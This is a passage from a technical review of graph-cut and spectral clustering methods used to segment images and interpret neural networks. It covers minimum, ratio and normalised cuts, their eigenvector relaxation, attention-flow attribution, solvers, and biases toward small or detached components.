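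DiffCut needs the finer gradation because it divides a photograph into many regions. It splits the graph in two, then keeps splitting each part until the value of the next cut would be too high. Its features are the output of the last self-attention block in the encoder of a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Couairon and colleagues avoid the attention maps, which they describe as capturing only very local relationships between patches. They used the same exponent of ten for all six image collections, whereas a threshold like TokenCut's 0.2 depends on how high the similarities tend to be in a particular model.

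Researchers have not settled whether to use features or attention. *Diffuse2Seg* (2026) goes back to the attention of a diffusion model. It averages the heads of two layers and uses the result directly as an affinity matrix. The researchers choose the relative weight of the two layers.

### Separating "what" from "where"

TokenCut and DiffCut both require an analyst to choose a layer. *Deciphering 'What' and 'Where' Visual Pathways* (Zhang, Yunis and Maire, 2023) avoids this choice by clustering the attention of all layers at once. In Stable Diffusion, an image generator with 16 self-attention layers of eight heads each, one photograph yields 128 graphs. Joining them into a single graph would make the eigenvectors impractical to compute. Instead, the method starts with ten random coordinates per patch and adjusts them over about 2,000 steps of gradient descent to fit all 128 graphs as well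 as possible on average. K-means then groups the patches by their coordinates.

The method's score does not depend on the direction of attention, even though the method uses the attention matrices without averaging them with their transposes. For each coordinate, the score has the form xᵀPx, where P is the attention matrix and x lists the patches' values for that coordinate. Replacing P with the average of P and its transpose gives the same result.

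Zhang and colleagues matched each region to the true label it overlapped most, then scored the overlap from 0 to 1 on the VOC photographs. With DINO, their method scored 0.78. An ordinary normalised cut scored 0.73 on the final layer's features and 0.58 on its attention, which supports the general preference for features when an analyst uses a single layer. Including every layer was convenient, but in a smaller test on Stable Diffusion, the last six layers scored 0.80 and all 16 scored 0.75.

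The more interesting result came from joining patches across photographs. Zhang and colleagues built two sets of graphs from the same seven attention blocks of Stable Diffusion. One set compares the queries of patches with the keys of others, as attention does, and the other compares values with values. They then tested what the resulting coordinates contained:

| Test | Query–key graph | Value–value graph |
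|---|---|---|
| Type of object or surface, COCO-Stuff (overlap, %) | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| Type of object or surface, Cityscapes (overlap, %) | 10.9 | 16.2 |
| Position of a patch (error, lower is better) | 19.5 | 43.1 |
| Type, with left and right as separate classes (overlap, %) | 10.1 | 5.1 |

The value graph is better at identifying what a patch shows, while the query–key graph is better at identifying where it is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model uses queries and keys to route information by spatial layout, and values to carry category information.

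The two graphs use the same photographs, model and nodes, and differ only in the source of their edges. A difference between their partitions therefore reflects a difference between two parts of the model, which makes this interpretation as well as segmentation. Someone who only wanted a good segmentation would keep just the value graph. The comparison also needed many photographs, because an object occupies one place within a single picture, so grouping by location and grouping by category produce similar regions.

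On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the advantage of the value graph shrinks to 11.4 against 9.7 when each group has to match a different category. The tests show what information an analyst can recover from each graph, but not that the model relies on it. Zhang and colleagues report no ablation of either pathway. The dataset-level comparison also covers only Stable Diffusion, and TokenCut's success with DINO suggests that keys can carry plenty of information about objects in other models. A graph comparing keys with keys in Stable Diffusion would have shown whether the split depends on where the features come from or how they are compared.

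### Attention as a flow network

A different kind of cut separates one chosen node from another. Abnar and Zuidema introduced a flow network in which every token has a node at every layer and each attention weight is the capacity of an edge, the most flow it can carry. They give equal weight to the attention matrix and to direct links from each token to itself in the next layer, because a transformer adds each token's previous representation to its new one. The maximum flow between an input token and an output estimates how much the token can contribute to that output.

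The max-flow min-cut theorem connects this to graph cuts. The largest flow between two nodes always equals the smallest total capacity that an analyst must remove to separate them. Take an output O, two intermediate nodes P and Q, and two input tokens X and Y, and leave out the direct links for simplicity:

| | P | Q | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0.8 | 0.2 | – | – |
| P | – | – | 0.3 | 0.7 |
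| Q | – | – | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The maximum flow between O and X is 0.5, with 0.3 passing through P and 0.2 through Q. The minimum cut removes the edges P–X and O–Q, whose capacities also sum to 0.5. Between O and Y, the maximum flow is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, and the minimum cut removes P–Y and Q–Y.

Q is on the input side of the cut for X but on the output side of the cut for Y. Its side depends on where the bottleneck lies in each case, not on its similarity to the other nodes there, so the two sides are not groups of related tokens. The useful result is the value of the cut, which is used to attribute the prediction to an input token.

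Abnar and Zuidema compared the flows and raw attention with the effect of replacing each input token with a blank. In a small transformer trained to predict whether a verb is singular or plural, the rank correlation at the last layer was 0.70 for flow and 0.29 for raw attention. For DistilBERT, a larger language model tested on film reviews, they used gradients for the comparison instead, and the correlations were 0.14 for flow and 0.09 for raw attention.

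When flow is used to score several inputs at once, the scores may not be unique, because the same total flow can take different routes. In the example, O can send out 1.0 in total, of which X may receive anything from 0.2 to 0.5 and Y the rest. Y may therefore come out as equally important as X or four times as important, depending on which optimal solution is used. *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) adds a penalty that rises steeply as the flow on any edge approaches zero or its capacity, which leaves exactly one best solution.

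They also prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a payoff fairly. However, they define the payoff of a set of tokens as the sum of the tokens' flows, and when a payoff is a sum, each member's Shapley value is its own term. The proof therefore does not show how much a token affects the model.

They also changed the capacities. Besides the average attention over heads, they tried the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight, and the product of attention and gradient, keeping only positive values in both cases. They tested these on five text datasets by masking the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how far the probability of the model's prediction fell. The product version beat all eleven outside methods on four datasets. On IMDB film reviews, the average fall was 0.498, against 0.371 for the best outside method, but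 on Amazon reviews the scores were close, at 0.439 and 0.434. On Yelp reviews it lost, 0.429 to 0.443.

On IMDB, flow through plain attention had the worst score, 0.313. A method that uses attention gradients without flow scored 0.337, and flow through gradients alone scored 0.491, so the improvement seems to require both flow and gradients.

Masking input tokens tests the scores at the ends of the network but not the routes in between. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, test the routes directly, without computing a cut. They keep a separate directed edge for every head, because copying a repeated sequence depends on particular heads, and weight each edge by the attention times the size of the value it carries. Working back from the answer, they select the few heaviest edges at each step, then disable the selected edges. In the small GPT-2, disabling about 71 edges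 lowered the score of the correct next word in a copying task by 4.42, compared with 0.09 for the same number of random edges. The selected edges carry far more attention than the random ones, so part of the gap reflects the amount of attention removed, as Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge. They have not measured how large that part is.

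## Minimum cut, ratio cut and normalised cut, and how each is solved

Dividing an affinity matrix requires an objective for comparing divisions and a way to find a good one. The standard objectives are minimum cut, ratio cut and normalised cut. All three start from the weight of the edges that a division removes, but they differ in how they account for the size of the parts.

### The three objectives on one graph

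In a graph of nine nodes, a, b, c and d all connect to one another with weight 1, and so do e, f, g and h. Edges of weight 0.4 join a to e and b to f, and node i connects only to h, with weight 0.5. Most people would split the graph between the two groups of four and keep i with h.

The degrees are 3.4 for a, b, e and f, 3 for c, d and g, 3.5 for h and 0.5 for i, which makes a total volume of 26.6. For two components A and B, with cut(A, B) for the weight between them, |A| for the number of nodes in A and vol(A) for its volume, the objectives are:

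- minimum cut: cut(A, B)
- ratio cut: cut(A, B)/|A| + cut(A, B)/|B|
- normalised cut: cut(A, B)/vol(A) + cut(A, B)/vol(B)

With more than two components, the last two formulas have one fraction for each component, with the weight leaving it on top.

| Objective | Isolating i | Separating a–d from e–i |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cut | 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Ratio cut | 0.5/1 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 | 0.8/4 + 0.8/5 = 0.36 |
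| Normalised cut | 0.5/0.5 + 0.5/26.1 = 1.02 | 0.8/12.8 + 0.8/13.8 = 0.12 |

The minimum cut isolates i, while the ratio cut and normalised cut divide the graph in the middle. No other division does better on any of the three objectives, because nearly all the others split a group of four, which cuts edges with a combined weight of at least 3.

Ratio cut and normalised cut differ more than this result suggests. If the edge between h and i had a weight of 0.3, isolating i would give a ratio cut of 0.34, and ratio cut would choose that over a cut through the middle. The normalised cut for isolating i would still be above 1. Dasgupta and Ng (2014) point out in *Which Clustering Do You Want?* that when a single node is cut off, all its weight crosses the boundary, so its fraction is 1 however weak its edges are. Normalised cut therefore never gains from cutting off one weakly connected node,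 although it can still favour small groups of several nodes.

*Spectral Theory of Unsigned and Signed Graphs Applications to Graph Clustering* (2016), a survey, treats ratio cut as a special case of normalised cut in which every node counts as 1, whatever its degree. Ratio cut is therefore reasonable when nodes have similar degrees, but degrees often differ widely in the graphs of neurons and tokens described so far. When Arora and colleagues clustered neurons in Llama, the Laplacian that corresponds to ratio cut gave far more uneven groups than the normalised Laplacian.

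*A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007), which many later papers follow, gives each objective in two forms. One has an extra factor of ½ that would halve every value in the table, so it helps to check which formula was used when comparing published values.

Some papers maximise the weight inside the components instead of minimising the weight between them. Shi and Malik show that both goals give the same two-way normalised cut. In the middle split, 12/12.8 of the left component's volume stays inside it and 13/13.8 of the right one's. These shares sum to 1.88, which is 2 minus the normalised cut of 0.12. The two goals are also equivalent for minimum cut, which doesn't divide by volume, because the weight inside the components and the weight between them always sum to the graph's total edge weight. Maximising the weight inside would therefore still isolate i, because that split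 keeps 12.8 of the total 13.3 inside the components, while the middle split keeps 12.5.

### Reading the normalised cut as a probability

A low normalised cut (n-cut), such as 0.12, means little until it is divided by k, the number of components. Filan and colleagues explain why in an appendix. They split each edge into two ends, one at each node, and give each end the edge's full weight. They then choose a component uniformly at random, and choose an edge end within it with probability proportional to its weight. The n-cut divided by k is the probability that the chosen edge leads out of the component.

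For the middle split, this probability is 0.12/2, or 6%. For the split that isolates i, it is 51%, because half the time the random choice is i, whose only edge leads out of its component. That edge carries only 3.8% of the graph's total weight, but the measure counts a component of one node as much as a component of eight.

Dividing by k also makes results with different numbers of components easier to compare. Filan and colleagues trained ten fully connected networks on handwritten digits, pruned them, and divided each into four, seven and ten components. The average n-cuts were 2.00, 4.56 and 7.14, which correspond to probabilities of 50%, 65% and 71%. With four components, networks with shuffled weights scored 51%, almost the same as the trained networks. A random assignment to four equal components would give about 75%, so most of the improvement over random assignment comes from searching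 for a good division. Networks trained with dropout did better, scoring 46% against 51% for shuffled weights.

Each term of the normalised cut is also the chance that the random walker described earlier leaves a component in one step. Meila and Shi prove this in *Learning Segmentation by Random Walks* for a walker that has moved for long enough that its share of time at each node is proportional to the node's degree. In the middle split, the chance is 0.0625 for the left component and 0.058 for the right, so an average visit lasts 12.8/0.8 = 16 steps on the left and about 17 on the right. When i is a component by itself, a visit to it lasts one step.

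### Replacing labels with real numbers

A computer can find the minimum cut easily, but finding the lowest normalised cut is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in manageable time as the graph grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Shi and Malik include a proof by Papadimitriou that the problem is NP-hard even for graphs laid out as grids.

According to von Luxburg, ratio cut and normalised cut are harder to solve than minimum cut because they require the parts to be balanced. The number of possible divisions does not explain the difference, because it is the same for all three problems. Nine nodes allow 255 two-way divisions, and the 1,818 nodes of the digit network described earlier allow a number with 547 digits. Spectral clustering avoids the difficulty by solving an easier problem and converting the answer back into a division.

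The derivation starts by writing a division as a list of labels, u, with one number for each node. Any two values would distinguish A from B, but the algebra is simplest with √(vol(B)/vol(A)) for nodes in A and −√(vol(A)/vol(B)) for nodes in B. In the middle split, a to d get 1.04 and e to i get −0.96. With L for the graph Laplacian (the degree matrix D minus the affinity matrix), the following holds for any list of numbers:

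uᵀLu = the sum over all edges of weight × (difference between the labels at its two ends)²

An edge inside a component adds nothing, because its ends have the same label. The edges between the components add 0.8 × (1.04 + 0.96)², or 3.20. Dividing by the total volume of 26.6 gives 0.12, the normalised cut. The total volume also equals uᵀDu, the sum of each node's degree times its squared label, so the objective becomes:

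n-cut = uᵀLu / uᵀDu

The formulation so far is exact, but the problem is still hard because the labels can take only two values. The relaxation allows the labels to be any real numbers, provided they sum to zero when each is multiplied by its node's degree. The two-valued labels above already meet this condition. Without it, the best solution would be to give every node the same number, which makes the ratio zero but does not divide the graph.

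At the lowest point of the ratio its derivative is zero, which leads to the equation:

Lu = λDu

A list u that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector, and the number λ that goes with it, its eigenvalue, equals the ratio. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0 and belongs to the list in which all entries are equal. The condition rules that list out, so the solution is the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue, usually called the second eigenvector. For the nine-node graph, λ₂ is 0.109, and the entries are as follows, scaled so that a has the value 1:

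| Node | a, b | c, d | e, f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 1.00 | 1.19 | −0.90 | −1.09 | −1.13 | −1.27 |

For example, in the row for i, the left side of the equation is 0.5 × (−1.27) − 0.5 × (−1.13) = −0.07, and the right side is 0.109 × 0.5 × (−1.27), which rounds to −0.07.

A splitting point turns the entries back into a division. Splitting at zero separates a–d from e–i, which is the best division. TokenCut splits at the average of the entries. Shi and Malik prefer to try several evenly spaced splitting points and keep the one with the lowest normalised cut. Ordering this graph's nodes by their entries allows only five different splits. Starting from i, their normalised cuts are 1.02, 0.88, 0.78, 0.12 and 0.86, so the search also finds the best division. The search takes little computation and helps when zero is a poor place to split.

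For ratio cut, the same derivation with node counts in place of degrees gives Lu = λu. In the second eigenvector, again scaled so that a is 1, h is −0.81 and i is −1.83. Splitting at zero still divides the graph in the middle, but i's value is now far from its neighbour's, which shows how a loosely attached node can distort the ratio-cut version.

### The algorithm for k components

With k components, the normalised cut is a sum of k such ratios, and each component has its own list of labels. Relaxing all of them at once gives the eigenvectors with the k smallest eigenvalues. The full procedure, which Filan and colleagues applied to their weight graphs, is:

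1. Start from a symmetric affinity matrix with no negative entries, and leave out any node with a degree of zero.
2. Compute the degrees and the Laplacian L = D − W, where W is the affinity matrix.
3. Solve Lu = λDu for the k smallest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors.
4. Write the eigenvectors side by side as columns, so that each node has a row of k coordinates.
5. Group the rows with k-means, from several random starting points, and keep the best result.
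6. Compute the n-cut of the resulting components from the original affinity matrix.

The last step matters because the eigenvalues describe the relaxed problem, not the division that k-means produced. The number of random starts also matters. Filan and colleagues used ten for their small networks but raised the number to 100 for large image networks, where the results were less stable.

Some programs use a symmetric form of the matrix, D^(−1/2)LD^(−1/2), whose eigenvectors have the same entries multiplied by the square root of each node's degree. In the nine-node graph, this would make the row for i about 40% as long as the row for h, although the two point in nearly the same direction. Ng, Jordan and Weiss, whose version of the algorithm von Luxburg describes alongside Shi and Malik's, therefore rescale every row to length 1 before running k-means. Without this step, k-means on the symmetric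 matrix's eigenvectors may group nodes by degree.

Bolla (2010), in *Spectral graph clustering*, gives a reason for the k-means step. She shows that the more tightly the nodes' coordinates gather around k centres, the closer the eigenvectors come to describing an actual division. Her derivation weights each node by its degree, whereas the usual algorithm weights all nodes equally, so the two may give different components in a graph with many nodes of very low degree. Bolla also notes that the first eigenvector can be left out because it is constant and doesn't help to tell nodes apart.

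The alternative is to split the graph in two and then split each part again. Shi and Malik recommend solving a new eigenvector problem for each part rather than using the third eigenvector of the whole graph, which in theory should show how to subdivide the first two parts. The error from relaxing the labels builds up with each eigenvector, and each one must also be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, a requirement unrelated to the graph's structure.

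They stop when the normalised cut of the next split exceeds a limit. They also ignore eigenvectors whose entries vary smoothly, since many splitting points would then be about equally good. To detect this, they make a histogram of the entries and divide the smallest bin count by the largest. A clear split leaves some bins nearly empty, so they reject an eigenvector if the ratio is above 0.06. This check would also suit graphs of neurons, where nobody can see by eye that a boundary cuts through a uniform region.

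A later eigenvector can also describe a different division of the same nodes. Dasgupta and Ng use this to cluster product and film reviews. The strongest division may follow the subject of the reviews, while a weaker eigenvector separates favourable from unfavourable reviews. Dasgupta and Ng show a person the most typical words for each eigenvector and let that person choose an eigenvector. If the eigenvectors of a network's graph behave similarly, combining them all in one k-means step could mix several meaningful divisions.

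### What the relaxation loses

In the nine-node graph, the relaxation leads to the best division and also provides a lower bound for checking it. The relaxed problem allows every labelling that the original allows and many more, so its minimum can't be higher. No two-way division of this graph can have an n-cut below 0.109, and the middle split has an n-cut of 0.120. For k components, Bolla gives the corresponding bound as the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues. An analyst has already computed these eigenvalues and can report their sum next to the n-cut. If the two are close, a better solver could reduce the n-cut only slightly.

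If they are far apart, either the solver did badly or the limit is too low, and the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which. Von Luxburg stresses that spectral clustering can be worse than the best division by an arbitrarily large factor. Her example is Guattery and Miller's "cockroach graph", a ladder with the rungs missing from one half. Suppose each side rail has 100 nodes and 50 rungs remain. Cutting both rails where the rungs begin removes two edges and leaves two components of 100 nodes, with a ratio cut of 0.04. Spectral clustering for ratio cut instead separates one rail from the other, which removes all 50 rungs and gives a ratio cut of 1, 25 times as much. The factor grows with the length of the ladder. Von Luxburg adds that no efficient algorithm is known to stay within a constant factor of the best balanced cut, so the other solvers have the same problem. In her view, people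 use the spectral relaxation mainly because it is a standard linear algebra problem that is easy to solve, not because its solutions are especially good.

Meila and Shi describe when the method is exact. The eigenvectors take a single value on each component if all the nodes in a component have the same total probability of moving to each of the other components. Their later paper, *A Random Walks View of Spectral Segmentation* (2001), covers all the exact cases. The nine-node graph does not meet the condition, since a walker at node a crosses to the other side with probability 0.4/3.4, or about 12%, while a walker at node c cannot cross in one step. This is why c has a larger entry than a. The crossing probabilities must be equal within a component but need not be small, so spectral clustering can group nodes that have similar connections to the rest of the graph, even if they have few connections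 to one another.

### What Cheeger's inequality guarantees

Cheeger's inequality connects the second eigenvalue to the best possible two-way division. It uses a close relative of the normalised cut, the Cheeger constant h. For every set of nodes with at most half of the total volume, divide the weight leaving the set by the set's volume. The lowest result is h. The lowest two-way n-cut always lies between h and 2h. In the form that Bolla gives, the inequality is:

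λ₂/2 ≤ h ≤ √(2λ₂)

When λ₂ is at most 1, she tightens the upper limit to √(λ₂(2 − λ₂)). In the nine-node graph, h is 0.8/12.8 = 0.0625, which is much closer to the inequality's lower limit of 0.054 than to its upper limit of 0.453.

A high λ₂ therefore means that no good two-way division exists, and a very low λ₂ means that one does. The usual proof shows that at least one splitting point along the second eigenvector meets the limit of √(2λ₂), which is a good reason to search the splitting points instead of always splitting at zero.

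The guarantee is compatible with von Luxburg's warning because it limits the value of the resulting division, but not the ratio of that value to the best one. If the best division had h = 0.0001, the inequality would guarantee only a value of 0.02 or less, and 0.02 is low but 200 times the best value.

The guarantee is weaker for more than two components. Filan and colleagues cite an extension by Lee, Gharan and Trevisan that relates the kth eigenvalue to a k-way version of h. Bolla gives an upper limit on the k-way n-cut itself, but it applies only if the nodes' coordinates fall into k tight, well-separated clusters. This limit is of little help to an analyst, who usually wants to know whether such clusters exist.

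Filan and colleagues designed the regulariser described earlier to make a network easier to divide by lowering its eigenvalues. Training can reduce an eigenvalue directly because eigenvalues change smoothly with the weights, whereas a division jumps from one set of components to another. Filan and colleagues added the second, third and fourth eigenvalues to the training penalty of a small digit network. In pruned networks the average n-cut fell from 7.11 to 5.51, and accuracy on test images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, the n-cut fell from 10.02 to 8.93, but shuffled copies of the same networks averaged even lower, at 8.14. The penalty here seems to have changed the sizes of the weights so that almost any arrangement of them would divide easily. A low eigenvalue shows that a graph can be divided, but training can produce one without giving the network an organised structure.

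### Other solvers

Computing all the eigenvectors takes roughly n³ operations for n nodes. For a photograph of 900 patches, that is about 700 million operations, which an ordinary computer handles quickly. For the 86,016 neurons that Shilov and colleagues studied, it would be about 600 trillion, and the full affinity matrix would take up 59 gigabytes in double precision.

Shi and Malik avoid most of this computation with the Lanczos method, which finds only the few eigenvectors that the cut needs. It repeatedly multiplies the matrix by a vector, and each multiplication uses only the edges that exist. On their images, the number of multiplications was usually below the square root of n. If the same held for the digit network, with its 1,818 nodes and 399,872 edges, the multiplications would take about 34 million operations instead of 6 billion. They also found that they could randomly discard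 up to 90% of the edges in large pixel neighbourhoods without changing the eigenvectors. Pixels have many interchangeable neighbours, but a trained network may depend on a few particular edges, so discarding edges at random would need to be tested there.

**Max-flow algorithms** find the minimum cut between two chosen nodes exactly. A common one takes at most about n³ steps and is usually much faster. The cut depends on which nodes are chosen. In the nine-node graph, the minimum cut between a and g is the middle split, while the one between a and i isolates i. These algorithms are useful for studying what links a particular input to a particular output, as in the attention-flow work described earlier. The Stoer–Wagner algorithm finds the minimum cut of the whole graph exactly, without any chosen nodes, but that cut usually just separates one loosely connected node from the rest.

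**METIS**, which Jiao and colleagues used on tokens, keeps the parts nearly equal in size. It merges strongly connected nodes until the graph is small, divides the small graph, and then undoes the merges step by step, moving nodes across the boundary wherever this lowers the cut value. Its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of edges, so it is one of the few options for graphs with millions of nodes. It accepts only whole-number edge weights, so fractional weights such as 0.4 must first be scaled up to whole numbers.

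The drawback is that the parts must be equal in size. The idealised photograph from the previous section has 100 object patches and 800 background patches, with each group fully linked within itself. Two equal parts would have 450 patches each, so 350 background patches would have to join the object, and the cut would remove 157,500 edges. Separating the object from the background would remove almost none. METIS was designed to divide large calculations among processors, where equal parts are the goal, but requiring equal sizes for interpretation needs a separate justification.

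**The Nyström approximation** reduces the computation needed for dense graphs. The analyst picks a random sample of nodes, computes only the affinities between the sample and all the nodes, solves the eigenvector problem for the sample, and estimates the eigenvector entries for the rest. With 1,000 sampled neurons out of 86,016, this takes 86 million affinities instead of 3.7 billion. The method works best when the components are large and every pair of nodes has some similarity. It would be poor at finding small groups of neurons, like the group of six that favours words beginning with a vowel. A random sample of 1,000 would include at least one of the six only about 7% of the time, and otherwise the calculation would leave out every edge within the group.

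**Gradient descent** can also replace the eigenvector calculation, as in Zhang and colleagues' method described earlier. Their method took 154 seconds per photograph, or 67 seconds with stored attention matrices, which is slow compared with solving one ordinary eigenvector problem of the same size. Gradient descent suits sets of graphs that are too large to combine, but its coordinates are only approximately perpendicular, so the method needs an extra step to separate them.

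**Learned solvers** train a second neural network to assign nodes to components. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Normalized Cut* that solving the problem in two stages gives a worse result than solving it in one, because k-means does not take into account the cut it is meant to minimise. Their network takes a node's features and returns k probabilities, one for each component. Training minimises the normalised cut directly, using these probabilities in place of fixed labels. Because the volumes of the components depend on the probabilities, the method alternates between estimating the volumes and training the network.

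The softened cut also needs a penalty to prevent a useless solution. If the network gave every node of the nine-node graph a 50% chance of belonging to each component, all the labels would be equal and the softened cut would be zero. The penalty is γ/2 times a measure of how far the components overlap, where the researcher chooses γ. It comes to γ/2 for the 50–50 answer, while the middle split has no penalty and a cut of 0.12. With γ below about 0.24, the useless answer would therefore have a lower training loss than the correct one.

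A learned solver can handle larger graphs because it trains on small batches, and a batch of 1,000 nodes needs only a 1,000 by 1,000 affinity matrix. After training, it can also assign nodes it has never seen, whereas the eigenvectors cover only the nodes in the graph. It could therefore assign patches from thousands of new photographs to the same set of components. But each node needs a list of features, which patches already have but the analyst would have to construct for the neurons of a weight graph. The solver is also a second network, and not needing one was part of the appeal of graph cuts for interpretability.

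| Solver | What it finds | Main cost | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-flow | Exact minimum cut between two nodes | At most about n³ steps | The question names a source and a target |
| All eigenvectors | Relaxed normalised cut | About n³ operations | Up to a few thousand nodes |
| Lanczos | The same, from only the eigenvectors needed | One pass over the edges per multiplication | Large graphs with few edges per node |
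| Recursive splitting | A hierarchy of two-way cuts | One eigenvector problem per split | Components nest inside one another |
| METIS | Low cut value with nearly equal parts | Roughly proportional to the number of edges | Very large graphs where equal parts make sense |
| Nyström | Estimate of the relaxed normalised cut | Affinities between a sample and all nodes | Large, dense graphs with large components |
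| Neural Normalized Cut | Softened normalised cut | Training a network on batches | Nodes with features, and new nodes to assign |

Most graphs in this field, such as those of GPT-2's heads, image patches and the digit networks, have fewer than 2,000 nodes, which is small enough for the ordinary method. At these sizes an analyst gains little from an approximation and can run several solvers on the same affinity matrix. If the solvers return different components with nearly the same n-cut, none of the divisions is enough better than the others to justify interpreting it.

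## Small and unbalanced components: causes and corrections

A division can have a very low cut value and still be useless if it only separates a few nodes that barely connect to the rest. The opposite error is to cut through the middle of a large natural group to even out the volumes. Both errors come from the objective, so a better solver won't fix them.

### Why small parts have small cuts

Dasgupta and Ng credit Wu and Leahy (1993) with noticing that minimum cut tends to isolate small sets of nodes. Shi and Malik explain that this happens because fewer edges cross the boundary of a small set. Suppose ten nodes all connect to one another with weight 1. Separating s of them from the rest cuts s × (10 − s) edges, which is 9 edges for one node, 16 for two and 25 for five. Minimum cut therefore isolates a single node, even though the graph contains no groups.

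Normalised cut removes the effect completely in this graph. Every node has degree 9, so the two fractions are (10 − s)/9 and s/9, which sum to 10/9, or about 1.11, for every s. When a graph has no structure, the normalised cut value does not depend on component size.

### Where normalised cut still fails

Now take the nine-node graph from the previous section and replace the single outlier with a pair of nodes, i and j. An edge of weight 1 joins them, and an edge of weight 0.05 joins i to h. The two groups of four and the two edges of 0.4 between them stay the same. The normalised cuts are:

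- isolating i and j: 0.05/2.05 + 0.05/25.65 = 0.026
- separating a–d from the rest: 0.8/12.8 + 0.8/14.9 = 0.116

Normalised cut can isolate a pair of nodes because it measures a component's size by edge weight, not by number of nodes. A component with total edge weight w inside it and b leaving it contributes b/(2w + b) to the n-cut. A single node without an edge to itself has w = 0 and so contributes 1, but two nodes joined by one edge can contribute close to zero if w is much larger than b.

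Marin, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Kernel clustering*, call this the sparse subset bias. They point out that the usual argument for normalised cut considers one isolated point and assumes zeros on the diagonal of the affinity matrix. But many similarity measures give each node a similarity of 1 to itself. If the analyst leaves those values in, even a single node can have a near-zero fraction.

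This could affect a token graph like TokenCut's. Suppose that in the idealised photograph, with 100 object patches and 800 background patches, 1% of the object–background pairs are similar enough to get an edge of 1. Separating the object from the background then gives an n-cut of about 0.075. A stray patch that resembles no other patch has 899 edges of 0.00001 and an edge of 1 to itself, so isolating it gives an n-cut of only about 0.009. TokenCut uses the largest eigenvector entry to choose the foreground, so it would probably return the stray patch as the object. Setting the diagonal to zero prevents this for a single stray patch, but two stray patches that resemble each other could still be split off together.

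Marin and colleagues trace the bias to the way normalised cut treats nodes with low degrees. They show that normalised cut is equivalent to average association with two changes. Average association maximises the weight inside each component divided by its number of nodes. The first change divides each edge weight by the degrees of both its nodes, and the second counts each node in proportion to its degree. In the ten-node graph, the first change leaves the edge between i and j at 1/(1.05 × 1) = 0.95 but reduces the edge between a and b to 1/(3.4 × 3.4) = 0.09. The two edges started with equal weights, but the one in the sparse region is now eleven times heavier. The second change only partly offsets this.

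Switching to plain average association does not solve the problem, because it has the opposite bias. Marin and colleagues prove that it isolates the densest clump of points when similarity falls off quickly with distance. When they used it to cluster photographs from four categories, based on features from an image-recognition network, three of the four clusters each contained a few points from the densest regions, and the fourth contained 71% of the photographs. The result scored 0.38, where 1 means perfect agreement with the true categories. Connecting each photograph to a fixed number of nearest neighbours instead raised the score to 0.90, although ordinary k-means on the same features reached 0.89.

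### Dangling sets in sparse graphs

Zhang and Rohe (2018), in *Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance*, show that a sparse graph with some randomness in its edges can contain a huge number of badly attached sets of nodes, whereas a single badly attached pair would be easy to spot and remove. They study graphs in which every edge has weight 1, and define a dangling set as g nodes that form a tree (a connected graph with no loops) and have exactly one edge to the rest of the graph. A dangling set has g − 1 internal edges, so the formula b/(2w + b) gives a fraction of 1/(2g − 1), or 1/11 for six nodes.

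They compare this with a random graph that has two real groups of equal size, where p is the chance of an edge between two nodes in the same group and q is the chance of an edge between two nodes in different groups. Each real group has a fraction of about q/(p + q). If edges within groups are ten times as likely as edges between them, this is also 1/11, however many nodes the graph has. A dangling set of seven nodes, with a fraction of 1/13, would therefore score better than a real group containing half the nodes in a million-node graph.

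Zhang and Rohe prove that if a fixed share of the nodes have only a few expected edges each, the expected number of dangling sets of any given size g grows in proportion to the size of the graph. These sets arise by chance, so another sample from the same source would have them in different places. Each pair of them also adds at least one eigenvalue below 1/(g − 1) if the rest of the graph is large enough. Requesting a few extra components can therefore absorb the outliers in the ten-node graph, but not in a graph with thousands of dangling sets, where the eigenvector that describes the real division may come after hundreds of others.

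"Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance" tested spectral clustering for overfitting on 37 real networks, including social networks, road maps and web links. Zhang and Rohe randomly removed half of each network's edges, divided the graph using the remaining half, and scored the division on the removed edges. The score was conductance, the fraction of the smaller side's connections that cross to the other side. Ordinary spectral clustering typically split off a few hundred nodes or fewer. In some networks, none of the removed edges connected two nodes within the smaller side, so its conductance on those edges was 1, the worst possible score. An analyst could run a similar check on activation graphs by building one graph from each half of the inputs, finding components in the first, and scoring them on the second.

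The theory doesn't directly apply to trained networks. A digit network with 90% of its weights pruned still has about 44 edges per node, far too many for such trees to form by chance. But if a few weights are much larger than the others, the small ones have little effect, and the graph behaves as if it were much sparser.

### Near-zero cuts in trained networks

Filan and colleagues found that some networks trained with L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squares of the weights, had an n-cut close to zero when divided into twelve components, apparently because small groups of neurons had almost no connection to the rest. They had already left out neurons with no remaining weights, but this did not remove the detached groups, whose neurons still connect to one another. They considered these n-cut values misleading about the bulk of the network, so they retrained until the n-cut was well above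 zero.

Filan and colleagues' judgement about the individual networks seems right, but retraining those with near-zero n-cuts changes what the published averages mean. The L2 averages cover only networks selected by their n-cut, which is the quantity under study. The paper says only that near-zero values came up occasionally, so readers can't tell what share of L2 networks the averages represent. Removing the lowest values raises the average n-cut, which makes L2 networks look less clusterable. It does not affect the main results for networks trained with dropout or without regularisation.

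The test also detects only extreme cases. The n-cut sums a fraction for each of the twelve components, so it can approach zero only if nearly every component is a detached group. A network with just one detached group would pass. In the pruned digit networks without regularisation, going from ten components to twelve raised the average n-cut from 7.14 to 8.88, or about 0.87 per added component. A detached group adds almost nothing to the sum, so having one in place of an ordinary component would lower the total by roughly that amount. The pruned L2 digit networks averaged 8.34 and their shuffled copies 8.60, so one detached group in some of the networks could account for the whole difference of 0.26.

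The shuffled copies can have detached groups too, and Filan and colleagues describe no similar test for them. Several of their averages are strikingly low:

| Pruned network | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, L2 | 8.34 | 8.60 |
| Digits, L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 |
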